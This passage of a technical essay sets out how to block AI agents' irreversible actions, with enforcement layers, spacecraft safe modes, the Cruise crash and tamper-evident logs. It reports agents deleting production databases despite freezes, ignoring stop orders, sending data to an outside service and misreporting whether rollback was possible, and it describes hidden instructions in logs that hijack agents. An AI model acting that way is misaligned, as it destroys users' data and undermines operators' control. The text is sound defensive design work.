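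The order of actions also matters. Suppose the example agent deletes old backups in the morning to free up space, then deletes a table of customer records in the afternoon. An enforcement point that checks each action separately might allow the first as housekeeping and the second on the assumption that a backup exists. Before allowing the second, it would need current information on whether the backup is still there. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) describes Agent-Lock, an enforcement layer for AI agents that respond to security alerts. Agent-Lock copies its labels for critical machines from the company's inventory every hour and then caches them for up to an hour, so a label could be almost two hours out of date. That delay is acceptable for a list of servers, but not for checking whether a backup still exists.

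Reversible actions can also become irreversible in bulk. If an agent makes 60 wrong edits a minute for an hour, and a clerk needs two minutes to find and correct each one, the corrections take 120 hours, or three working weeks. The company could restore last night's backup instead, but it would lose today's correct edits. Under Agent-Lock, if an agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds, a person has to decide on the next one. Slower sequences would not trigger that rule, so Agent-Lock also gives each machine and each user account a quota of disruptive actions per period.

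### Why a rule in the prompt is not a block

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to restrict what the agent could do, but nothing enforced it. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). According to SFist (2025), the agent had also been instructed to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

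Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback function, and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Lemkin apparently had no such mode when he declared his freeze, so he had to rely on the agent to obey it.

A language model receives a written rule as text, along with the user's request, the files it has read and its own earlier steps, and all of these influence its next action. The rule makes a forbidden action less likely, but if the model produces one anyway, the software that runs its tools will carry it out, because no component checks the action against the rule. An agent that takes 60 actions a minute and breaks a rule once in every 10,000 actions would break it about every three hours. Crane writes,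 "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". He also cites an earlier case in which a user of Cursor, the editor that PocketOS used, typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the order and then ran more commands.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness, since a malicious email reaches the model in the same form as the company's rules. In Addington's tests, an agent based on GPT-4 with no enforcement layer often followed instructions in a log entry over its operator's. Newer models may well resist this better, but that would only make the forbidden action less likely.

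Written rules can't be the only protection against an irreversible action, but they are still useful. An agent that usually follows them will send fewer requests that the enforcement point has to refuse, and will waste less time on actions that can't succeed.

The agent is also unreliable about whether an action is reversible. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work in his case, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack, a technology news site, notes that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, which discards all later changes, including those to the database. PocketOS's agent seems to have made the opposite error. It said afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy, though such an explanation is weak evidence. An enforcement point therefore needs its own information about what each action does.

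### Means of blocking

The most direct block is to revoke the agent's credentials, the keys and tokens that identify it to other systems. A database, for example, then refuses the agent's requests whatever the model produces. But operators usually revoke credentials after the trigger, and an agent can do a great deal of damage by then. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, an operator who took only ten seconds to notice the problem and revoke the credentials would have lost about 4,700 files.

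Revocation also covers only the credentials that the operator knows about. PocketOS's agent found a token that Crane had created for adding and removing web domains. Crane did not know that it could also delete volumes. He and Railway disagree about whose fault that was. Crane writes that Railway's tokens were not limited by operation, environment or resource, so each gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, tied to one workspace or one project, but admits that Railway's setup made the broadest one the easiest to create. Both seem partly right, because a token tied to one project would have limited where the agent could act but, on Abdelwahab's description, would not have separated managing domains from deleting volumes.

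Microsoft never gives its agent a usable credential. The agent receives a placeholder that is valid for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A component outside the agent's environment checks the request before replacing the placeholder with a real, short-lived credential. The operator can therefore stop the agent from one place, without first searching for copies of its credentials.

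Read-only access blocks both writes and deletions. The database administrator gives the agent's account only read permission, and the database refuses any other operation. In production, Microsoft lets its agent read freely, requires human approval for writes, and blocks deletions entirely. Microsoft says this policy is safe but treats every change alike, and is working on a separate guard that considers the operation, the target and the evidence for acting.

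An incident with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that customers rent, shows why evidence matters. Microsoft's agent was instructed to complete five safety checks before releasing a machine. A logging service failed after the third, and the agent released the machine anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one in which a release had been safe. Finer rules are attractive in normal operation because approvals slow down useful work. In a restricted state, the company already has reason to doubt the agent's judgement, so the cruder rule seems better.

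An allowlist permits only the actions on it. A denylist blocks only the actions on it, so it fails whenever its author forgets a harmful one. For example, a denylist that contains "delete" does not stop an agent from destroying a record by replacing every field with a blank. Allowlists instead block harmless actions that their authors didn't think of. Agent-Lock applies the allowlist principle to targets as well as actions, treating any machine missing from the company's inventory as one of the most critical.

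Closing outbound network access prevents data from leaving. Microsoft once asked its agent to interpret a screenshot without giving it a tool for reading images. The agent found a free text-recognition service online and uploaded the screenshot. It was a test image, but it could have contained customer data, which the agent's instructions told it not to send out. Microsoft now blocks all outbound connections by default, at a boundary that the model cannot change. Most agents need a few connections to do their work, and data can still leave through those.

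With soft deletion, the system hides the data that the agent deletes and keeps it for a set period, during which somebody can restore it. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that data deleted through the API would now be kept for 48 hours, and gave the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. The drawbacks are fairly small. A customer in the support thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* could not start a replacement service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit. Data that a person has asked the company to erase will also remain for two more days.

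Delayed execution is the more general version, and works for emails and payments as well as deletions. The system accepts the request but waits for a set time before carrying it out, and anyone with the authority can cancel it during that window. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how this works for a storage volume:

1. Railway checks that the user may change this environment. For a destructive change, the user must be an administrator and pass a second login check if the account has one.
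2. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead and emails the administrators.
3. It waits for a cancellation. If one arrives, it removes the mark and restores the volume.
4. If none arrives, it destroys the data. If the process itself fails, it removes the mark and reports the error.

The fourth step handles errors well because a failure leaves the data in place. However, an earlier part of the published code deletes the volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay or does not identify the user. A safer function would refuse an incomplete request, or at least delay the deletion.

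A window helps only if somebody notices the mistake before it closes. If the time until somebody notices follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* hours, the chance that nobody notices within a window of *W* hours is e^(−*W*/*m*). For a busy database with *m* = 12, a 48-hour window fails about 2% of the time. For an archive with *m* = 96, it fails about 61% of the time. At PocketOS, Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty. Companies should set longer windows for rarely used data, which they often overlook when deciding what to protect.

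Notifications help somebody notice sooner, if the right person reads them. The example agent handles the company's email, so notices about its pending deletions should go somewhere it can't access. The agent must also be unable to shorten the window.

### One refused request

Suppose that the example agent is in the restricted state and concludes that a customer record is a duplicate. It tries to delete the record. With an enforcement point that works like Agent-Lock's, the following happens:

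1. The agent submits a request in a fixed format that names the action, the target, the reason and the evidence. It has no direct connection to the database, so it cannot act without this request.
2. The enforcement point checks the format. If the target were missing, it would return an error and go no further.
3. It looks up the facts in its own records: the agent is in the restricted state, and the target is a live customer record.
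4. It compares the action with the list of actions allowed in the restricted state. Deletion is not on the list, so it refuses. Nobody had to foresee this particular request, because refusal is the default.
5. It writes the request, the decision and the version of the rules to the log.
6. It tells the agent that the rules do not allow deletions. The agent can still draft a note to the engineer about the possible duplicate.

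The request never reaches the database, so the record is unchanged. If the agent was right about the duplicate, the company keeps an unnecessary record until the restriction ends, which does almost no harm. Besides allowing or refusing a request, Agent-Lock can refer it to a person.

The reason the agent gives in step 1 helps the engineer who later reads the log, but it should have little influence on the decision. Agent-Lock's request format also has fields where the agent states the level of risk, its confidence and a plan for undoing the action. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably fill in these fields wrongly too.

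A capable agent may look for another way to do what one block prevents, so the blocks have to be independent of the agent and of each other. In the example, the agent's database account should have read-only access even though the enforcement point refuses deletions. The two blocks should also have separate administrator passwords and configuration files, so that one mistake cannot disable both.

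### Three designs and their tests

Agent-Lock decides before an action, *MI9* monitors sequences of actions as they happen, and *AIR* responds after a step has finished. Each system's developers ran its tests. They tested *MI9* and Agent-Lock only on invented cases, and *AIR* on working agents, but in test environments rather than a real company. The *AIR* totals in this table are sums of its published results.

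| | Agent-Lock | *MI9* | *AIR* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test set | 50 synthetic security cases, five runs each | 1,033 synthetic scenarios | 757 incidents that GPT-5 agents caused in three benchmarks |
| Main result | No harmful actions, against 14% to 22% without it | Blocked 57.8% of attempts | Detected 729 incidents (96%) |
| Harmless work stopped | 6% of valid actions | 0.0121% of detections were false | None of 85 safe tasks |
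| Added time | 54 milliseconds per action | No figure | 40% to 44% on safe tasks |

*AIR*'s three benchmarks cover agents that write and run code, agents that handle objects in a simulated home, and agents that use a web browser. The code agents caused 567 of the 757 incidents, and 445 of these belong to categories that the developers consider impossible to repair, such as posting sensitive files online. This classification seems too broad, since it includes writing a program with a badly chosen random seed, which a programmer could correct. But it clearly fits the eight deletions of sensitive files, all of which *AIR* detected after the files were gone. Each time, it wrote a rule to prevent a repeat. In the categories where repair was possible, the code agents repaired all 122 incidents.

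*AIR* is therefore mainly useful for incidents that the company can repair, and for preventing a second deletion after the first. For code agents, the check took about 7 seconds on average and the repair another 10 or 11, while PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. The lack of false alarms in 85 tasks is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actual false-alarm rate were 3.5%, a test of that size would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. The browser agent also completed only 8 of its 35 safe tasks, so the test provides little evidence of how *AIR* treats successful work.

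*MI9* has four levels of containment. At the first, the agent continues under closer monitoring, and a person checks its high-risk decisions. At the second, it may finish its current task but not start new plans. At the third, it loses certain tools or receives read-only versions of them. At the fourth, it runs in the isolated environment with simulated tools described earlier. The level depends on the type of violation and on a score for how autonomous, adaptable and persistent the agent is. The second level avoids leaving work half-finished, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the volume as part of its current task. The third level would have helped if *MI9* had applied it before the deletion.

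Two existing monitoring tools, each combined with a standard policy engine, blocked 11.6% and 2.0% of attempts in the same test, so *MI9*'s 57.8% is a large improvement. But a language model also generated the governance logs, so the test never restrained a running agent. *MI9* also treats stopping legitimate work by mistake as a worse error than missing an occasional violation of a sequence rule. By the threshold in the previous section, that preference is reasonable when a missed violation does little harm, but wrong for deleting a production database, where the company should accept many mistaken refusals to prevent one loss.

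Agent-Lock's approach fits irreversible actions best, but the evidence for it is limited. Its test set has 50 cases: 20 real threats, 15 harmless oddities, 10 logs with hidden instructions, and 5 logs forged to blame the company's own machines. Without enforcement, the GPT-4 agent took harmful or incorrect actions in 14% of runs on the harmless cases and 22% of runs on the logs with hidden instructions or forged content. Requiring only a fixed request format reduced these rates to 10% and 18%. Agent-Lock reduced both to zero, while the share of real threats handled correctly fell from 98% to 94%. Only 15 cases involve hidden instructions or forged logs, so an agent with a true failure rate of 18% per case would still make no errors on them about one time in twenty.

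Most of Agent-Lock's protection against hidden instructions came from rejecting actions whose evidence comes from an untrusted source, such as a field that any visitor to a website can fill in. When Addington turned this check off in a further test, the hidden instructions in 8 of 10 logs succeeded because the resulting requests were well formed. None succeeded with the check on. He tested only the stage that examines individual plans, not the rules about sequences, so nobody knows yet how well Agent-Lock handles individually harmless steps that together cause harm.

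Addington also offers a proof that Agent-Lock never lets the agent disrupt a machine in the most critical category. The proof assumes that the company has labelled those machines correctly, that an attacker can alter at most one log record per decision, and that each permitted call has exactly the expected effects. Railway's API broke the third assumption, because a call to delete one volume also removed access to its backups. A company that relies on such an enforcement point should therefore test each permitted call on a copy of its systems and check what else changes.

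## Choosing what the system does while restricted

Designers who block a restricted system's irreversible actions also have to decide what it does instead. Doing nothing is usually the cautious choice for an agent drafting a report, but a system that stops partway through a task can cause harm, some of it permanent.

### An abort that cost 13 months

On 20 December 1998, NASA's NEAR spacecraft started its main engine for a 15-minute burn, the first of several that would put it into orbit around the asteroid Eros. The engine shut down within a fraction of a second. In *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999), Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues traced the shutdown to a safety limit of 0.10 m/s² on sideways acceleration. The normal jolt of the engine starting probably exceeded 0.15 m/s². Engineers had recorded such a jolt at the engine's only earlier firing, but had not realised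 that it mattered.

This was a false trip that would have done fairly little harm by itself, since the team had a replacement burn ready for the next day. The serious damage came from the abort procedure. Its script lacked one command, and the spacecraft began to tumble. It fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kg of fuel. With its solar panels turned away from the Sun, its voltage fell until the data recorder switched off, which erased the detailed record of what had happened. Ground stations heard nothing for 27 hours. NEAR flew past Eros and rendezvoused with it 13 months late, with enough fuel for the mission but no margin. The review board ran more than 128 simulations and never reproduced the whole sequence.

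An abort script runs rarely, and usually when something else has already gone wrong, so errors in it can go unnoticed for years. Operators should test the transition into a restricted state at least as thoroughly as normal operation, though most companies probably test it less.

### Safe mode on a spacecraft

In a draft handbook on managing faults, NASA (2012) defines "safing" as a change of goal: the spacecraft drops some of its goals to preserve itself. It can't simply switch off, because it might freeze, run down its battery or lose contact with Earth for good. Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, lists what safe mode typically does on spacecraft from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs many of NASA's planetary missions:

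1. It switches off all equipment that the spacecraft does not need to survive, which saves power.
2. It turns the spacecraft to an orientation in which no part gets too hot or too cold. A solar-powered spacecraft also has to point its panels at the Sun.
3. It puts the remaining hardware into a safe condition.
4. It opens radio links in both directions through the low-gain antenna, which is slow but does not need accurate pointing.
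5. It ends the sequence of commands that the spacecraft was executing. The spacecraft then waits for instructions.

None of these steps depends on knowing the cause of the fault, so one response can cover many faults, including some that nobody predicted. Engineers on the ground diagnose the fault. NASA's handbook also requires designers to show that the fault that triggered safe mode cannot endanger the spacecraft while the spacecraft is in that mode.

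For most of a mission, a spacecraft loses little by entering safe mode. According to JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* (2025), the Juno spacecraft entered safe mode twice during one flyby of Jupiter in April 2025, probably because of radiation. Its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby, but Juno was due to pass Jupiter again a month later.

New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only flyby of Pluto. Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, reports from a NASA briefing that the main computer was overloaded by compressing stored data while writing the flyby commands to its memory. Onboard software switched to the backup computer and entered safe mode. Engineers lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m. (Sky & Telescope, 2015). According to NASA, signals took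 4.5 hours to reach Earth, so the switch had actually happened at about 9:25 that morning. Any command would take another 4.5 hours to arrive, so the spacecraft had to rely on its own programming for at least nine hours.

The team lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July to the end of the close approach. Some were lost because the mission's leaders chose to keep the instruments off until 7 July and concentrate on preparing the flyby. This was acceptable because the lost observations would have been made from far away. The same response on 14 July would have left the instruments off as the spacecraft passed Pluto. For the flyby, engineers therefore replaced safe mode with an "encounter mode", in which the computer restarts after a fault and rejoins the planned sequence within about seven minutes. They scheduled each of the most important observations twice, seven minutes apart,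 so that one restart could not spoil both.

Orbit insertion calls for similar treatment. The spacecraft has to fire its engine at the right moment to slow down enough for the planet's gravity to capture it, and if it enters safe mode instead, it flies past. According to NASA's handbook, such critical events usually need a "fail-operational" response, which keeps the spacecraft working through the fault. Morgan explains that at JPL, finishing the event takes priority over the spacecraft's safety while the event is under way. If a fault interrupts a critical sequence, the sequence continues once the fault response has finished, but an ordinary sequence that the response cancels does not restart by itself.

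The decision rule *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*) explains the change. Suppose a false trip during insertion would lose a $1 billion mission, while a justified one would save only $50 million worth of science from a spacecraft that has missed its planet. The threshold is then about 95%. During the years of cruising beforehand, it may be below 1%. Companies can also relax a trigger during a critical event, such as moving a hospital's records to another data centre, but the exemption should be short and end automatically, because an attacker who knows about it will attack while it is in force.

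### Handing over while recovery is still possible

Safe mode follows a fault, while the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, acts before a fault has done irreparable harm. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The high-performance controller is complex, and nobody can prove that it always behaves correctly. The high-assurance controller performs worse but is simple enough to verify. A third component monitors the system and switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the limits within which that controller can recover it. Engineers call the general method runtime assurance. They have to verify only the simple controller and the switch, so the complex controller can be of any kind, including an AI model.

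The timing of the switch is the difficult part. If the complex component sorts a list, the switch can wait for the result, check it, and have a slow but reliable program redo it if it is wrong. A car can't redo a collision. Consider a car that approaches an obstacle at speed *v*, with a backup controller that brakes at *a* and a delay of *t* before the brakes act. The car covers *vt* during the delay and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so control has to switch at a distance of at least

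*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 20 m/s, with a deceleration of 5 m/s² and half a second of delay, the stopping distance is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The complex controller may stay in charge until that distance, perhaps because it is about to steer round the obstacle, but if the switch happens any later, the simple controller cannot prevent a collision. At 30 m/s, the switch has to happen by 105 metres.

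The guarantee holds only if these numbers are right. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 90 metres to stop. If it still switches to the backup at 50 metres, it hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. Designers can assume the worst road, but then the backup takes over far more often than necessary, which is the false-trip problem again.

Some limits for software have the same form. Suppose that restoring the company's database takes 500 GB of free disk space, the example agent fills 2 GB a minute, and five minutes pass between an alarm and the restriction. The company should then restrict the agent when free space falls to 510 GB. But the company can't calculate a limit for many of the harms an office agent can do. It can't know how many odd emails a customer will tolerate before leaving, for example, so it has to refuse actions like sending email or hold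 them for approval.

### The minimal risk condition of automated vehicles

Automated vehicles have a version of safe mode called the minimal risk condition. The engineering association SAE defines it in J3016, its standard vocabulary for driving automation, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be minimal, so a car can reach this condition and still not be in a safe state.

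When a driver is present, the car can first try to hand over control. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a person sits in the driver's seat. When the system approaches its limits, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand, except in a severe failure. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. The system is still driving over that distance, so it has to recognise its limits well ahead. The driver serves as the backup controller, much as in Simplex, but hasn't been verified as a Simplex backup would be.

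### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

Robotaxis have no driver to take over. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running them in San Francisco when one hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road while pulling over. Cruise later released two reports, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the car. Koopman combined their timelines, and he advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise as favourably as possible. Smith (2024) adds that Quinn Emanuel also worked for GM, and that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

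The pedestrian was crossing against the signal at about 9:29 p.m. She had passed in front of the robotaxi and stopped in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her there, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and left the scene. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 | She enters the crossing. The robotaxi keeps accelerating towards it, because its software predicts that she will be out of the way |
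| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software wrongly registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
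| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the robotaxi to a halt |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

She survived with severe injuries. In its statement on the reports, Cruise wrote that the car "unavoidably struck her", but Exponent calculated that braking at −0.78 seconds would have avoided contact.

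The robotaxi's sensors had recorded ample evidence that the pedestrian was underneath. The left side camera could see her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. One front wheel spun against her body. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car moved on instead of making an emergency stop because it had failed to locate her, misjudged which part of the car hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Exponent found no broken hardware or software. The fallback relied on the same perception that had just failed, a dependence that NASA tells spacecraft designers to rule out in its handbook.

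A much cruder rule limited the harm. The software slowed the car because a wheel was slipping, and it didn't need to detect a pedestrian to do so. Without that rule, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff after any collision, and that designers should allow no movement until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone under the car. He suspects that public criticism of stalled robotaxis blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to automate the pullover. If so, Cruise had reduced a frequent, minor harm but overlooked a rare, severe one. Waiting a minute in the lane does little harm on a city street with a 40 km/h limit, but a stationary car on a motorway at night may well cause another crash, so the same fallback won't suit both roads.

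Cruise's staff then handled the information badly. The contractors in Arizona had seen the collision and could "hear the bumps", but 20 minutes later Cruise's incident team used the contractors' report to classify the event as minor. It was 3:45 a.m. before anyone stated clearly in the team's chat that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone working for Cruise did so.

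On 3 October, Cruise showed city officials the full video and discussed the dragging with them. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says Cruise did not tell it about the dragging that day. Quinn Emanuel's report, which did not include interviews with DMV staff, attributes this partly to a poor internet connection during the meeting. The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reportedly received the full video, but at their meeting Cruise did not show all of it or mention the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to that regulator on 3 and 11 October. Journalists saw a version of the video that ended at the impact. By the time of these discussions, more than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, including the chief executive.

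Cruise shared the full video with the DMV in mid-October, and the DMV suspended its permits on 24 October. SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the California Public Utilities Commission suspended them too. On 2 November, Cruise finally described the dragging to the federal regulator and recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and the company later cut 24% of its workforce.

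Koopman thinks Cruise was forced to stop operating more by its incomplete disclosure than by the collision. That may be right, but the regulators also had a safety reason, because the rest of the fleet kept driving for 22 days with the flaw that had made one car move off with a person underneath. Cruise's chief executive had called the collision an extremely rare event. A company that restricts one faulty system should restrict every copy of it until it knows whether the copies share the fault. The same applies to a company running hundreds of copies of one AI agent.

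### Stopping in the middle of a task

When the restriction arrives, an agent is usually halfway through something. The enforcement point can stop it at once, let the current indivisible step finish, or have somebody undo what the agent has done so far. A database migration, in which data moves from one structure to another, shows when each is right. Suppose that the example agent is moving customers' addresses out of the main customer table:

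1. It creates a new, empty table for addresses.
2. It copies a million addresses into that table, in batches of 1,000.
3. It switches the company's five web servers, one at a time, from the old addresses to the new table.
4. It deletes the old addresses.

If the trigger comes during the copying, the agent should stop at once. Each batch is a transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all, so the database discards an unfinished batch. The half-filled table does no harm because the website still uses the old addresses.

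The switch is different because stopping it after three servers leaves customers' changes in two places. Those three servers save changes in the new table, while the other two still read and write the old addresses. At 30 changes a minute, an hour's investigation leaves 1,800 changes divided between the two, and some parcels go to the wrong house. If each server takes 20 seconds to switch, finishing takes 40 seconds, during which customers make only 20 changes. If somebody has checked the copied data, finishing the switch is clearly better than stopping partway.

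But the trigger may have fired because the agent was mixing up addresses. Finishing the switch would then give all five servers the wrong data, so the company should undo it. Staff would return three servers to the old addresses, then transfer the changes that customers had saved in the new table in the meantime. The transfer is easy to forget, and without it those customers would lose their changes. Undoing a change can also make things worse if the diagnosis is wrong. At Knight Capital, staff undid the latest change and spread the fault to seven more servers.

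If the engineer doesn't yet know whether the copy is sound, she can stop customers from changing their addresses for an hour. This will annoy some customers, but it keeps both sets of addresses unchanged while she checks. The enforcement point should always block step 4, because that step would remove the easiest way to undo the others.

The agent should not finish or undo the step itself, because its judgement is in doubt. A short script that staff wrote and tested beforehand can do it, much as Simplex leaves recovery to the simple controller. Staff also need to list the indivisible steps in advance and give each a maximum duration, because an agent that could decide what counts as one step might treat the entire migration as one.

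Stopping the agent may also leave its work running. A database can keep executing a command after the program that sent it has stopped, and scheduled jobs or a second agent will also continue. The engineer has to cancel each of these where it runs.

Good design makes the choice less important. If the servers write every change to both places during the switch, both will have every customer's changes even if the agent stops after three servers. The agent can then stop at almost any moment, and the engineer has one less decision to make under pressure.

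### What responders need to keep

A restriction can also lock out the people who have to repair the system. On 4 October 2021, Facebook (now Meta) went offline for about six hours. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command to assess the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres, and it disconnected all of them (Facebook, 2021). A checking tool should have stopped the command but failed because of a bug.

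An automatic safety response then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, advertise their location to the rest of the internet. If a server cannot reach the data centres, it withdraws its advertisement, because the failure is treated as a sign that its own connection is faulty. This is sensible when one server loses its connection, because traffic goes to the others. That day every server lost the connection and withdrew, so nobody could find them even though they were still working. A company whose agents all enter a restricted state when they lose contact with a central server has the same weakness, and should decide beforehand what happens if they all lose contact at once.

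Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres through the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. Many of the tools they would have used to investigate depended on DNS. Richard (2022) confirms in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the fault also affected the internal systems staff used every day. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where physical security delayed them, and the equipment was designed to be hard to modify even with physical access.

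Once the network was back, the engineers restored services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new failures. The restoration went well, and Facebook's regular drills of taking a whole region offline had prepared the engineers for it, although they had never practised losing the entire network.

Spacecraft designers go further to protect access. Morgan explains that JPL's fault responses normally disable themselves after their last step, so that a false alarm cannot keep them running forever. But the response to a loss of commands from Earth repeats until a command arrives, because engineers may be able to repair other failures as long as the spacecraft can receive commands.

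At the example company, the engineer needs a login that doesn't depend on anything the agent can change or the restriction can cut off. She must also be able to read the logs and the current state of the database, lift or tighten the restriction by hand, and reach her colleagues if the company's email is on hold. Her analysis tools should work without the affected systems. If one of those tools is a commercial AI model, she needs an alternative, because such models have sometimes refused to help defenders.

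Emergency access is also useful to an attacker. Facebook judged that its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure, which seems reasonable for a company that attackers target every day. A smaller company can keep a separate emergency account, store its password in a safe, and set up an alert that goes to two people whenever the account is used. Somebody should test the account a few times a year with the normal login switched off.

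## Keeping logs that overseers can trust

Restricting an agent gives engineers time to investigate, but they can investigate only what was recorded. In its advice on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft explains that this matters more for AI than for ordinary software because engineers can usually reproduce a software fault by repeating the input, whereas a model may respond differently to the same prompt. The log may therefore be the only evidence of what happened, and the agent, an attacker and the company's own staff may all be able to change it.

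### What a log has to contain

An outsider should be able to reconstruct an incident from the log without relying on the company's explanation. The table shows what this requires for one action, the example agent's refused attempt to delete a duplicate customer record.

| Field | Example | Why an inspector needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time and sequence number | 14:22:09.142, entry 1,087 | To put events in order and notice gaps |
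| Session and user | Session 52, started by the sales team | To find who gave the task |
| Model, software and prompt versions | The exact version of each | To find other agents with the same fault |
| Inputs | The request, and each email or file the agent read | To find hidden instructions |
| Reasoning text, if available | "This record is a duplicate" | To form a theory of why the agent acted |
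| Tool call | Delete customer 4471 | To know exactly what the agent tried to do |
| Permissions in force | Restricted state, read-only access, rules version 12 | To check whether the controls worked |
| Decision and approvals | Refused, nobody asked to approve | To see who or what allowed or stopped the action |
| Result | Record unchanged | To know what needs repair |

A sample log entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of the security of open agent systems, links the session, the plan, the tool call and the permission used, so an investigator can search for every call that used a certain permission after the agent changed its plan. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A company can record these only if the model writes them down,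 and some model providers return only a summary of the reasoning.

Some important events involve no tool call. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists skill installations, credential access and updates to the agent's memory among the events to log. Memory updates are easy to overlook, but an attacker can use one to plant an instruction that may not take effect until days later.

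The log should contain a copy of each input, not just a link, because an attacker could delete the original email or change the web page. It also needs a reliable clock. If the database's clock is ten seconds behind the agent's, an inspector might be unable to tell which of about ten actions caused a change. Sequence numbers from a single logger establish the order of the agent's own actions, but comparing them with records from other systems still requires synchronised clocks.

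### Writing the entry before the action

The enforcement point should log each request and its decision before it lets the action run, then log the result in a second entry. If it logged only afterwards, an action that crashed the machine or wiped the disk might leave no trace. An inspector who finds a request without a result knows that something may have happened and which system to check.

Attackers can also exploit the delay before a log entry is saved. Many operating-system logs put events in a queue and save them a moment later. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) calls this delay the "tamper window", because attackers who have just taken over a machine can use it to alter the entries that show how they got in. The paper's logging system, Nitro, protects each entry cryptographically at the moment of the event.

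In the restricted state, the enforcement point should refuse every action it can't record, even though this means the agent can't act when the log is unavailable. In normal operation, the same rule would let one full disk stop the whole service, so a company might reasonably allow unrecorded reads for a few minutes while still refusing anything irreversible.

The agent should not be able to edit the log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. It is better for the enforcement point to write the log to another machine, using an account that can add entries but not change them. Whoever administers that machine could still change the log, but the methods in the next three sections make those changes detectable.

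### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value. A good one makes it infeasible to find two texts with the same value. In a hash chain, the logger calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *m*(*i*)),

where *m*(*i*) is the *i*th entry and *H* is the hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every entry so far.

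A toy hash function can show how this works. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is set to 7. Suppose the agent's log has four entries, and someone later changes the third from 40 deletions to 4.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reads 12 records | 229 | 229 |
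| 2. Edits 3 records | 102 | 102 |
| 3. Deletes 40 records (changed to 4) | 202 | 166 |
| 4. Sends 1 email | 263 | 147 |

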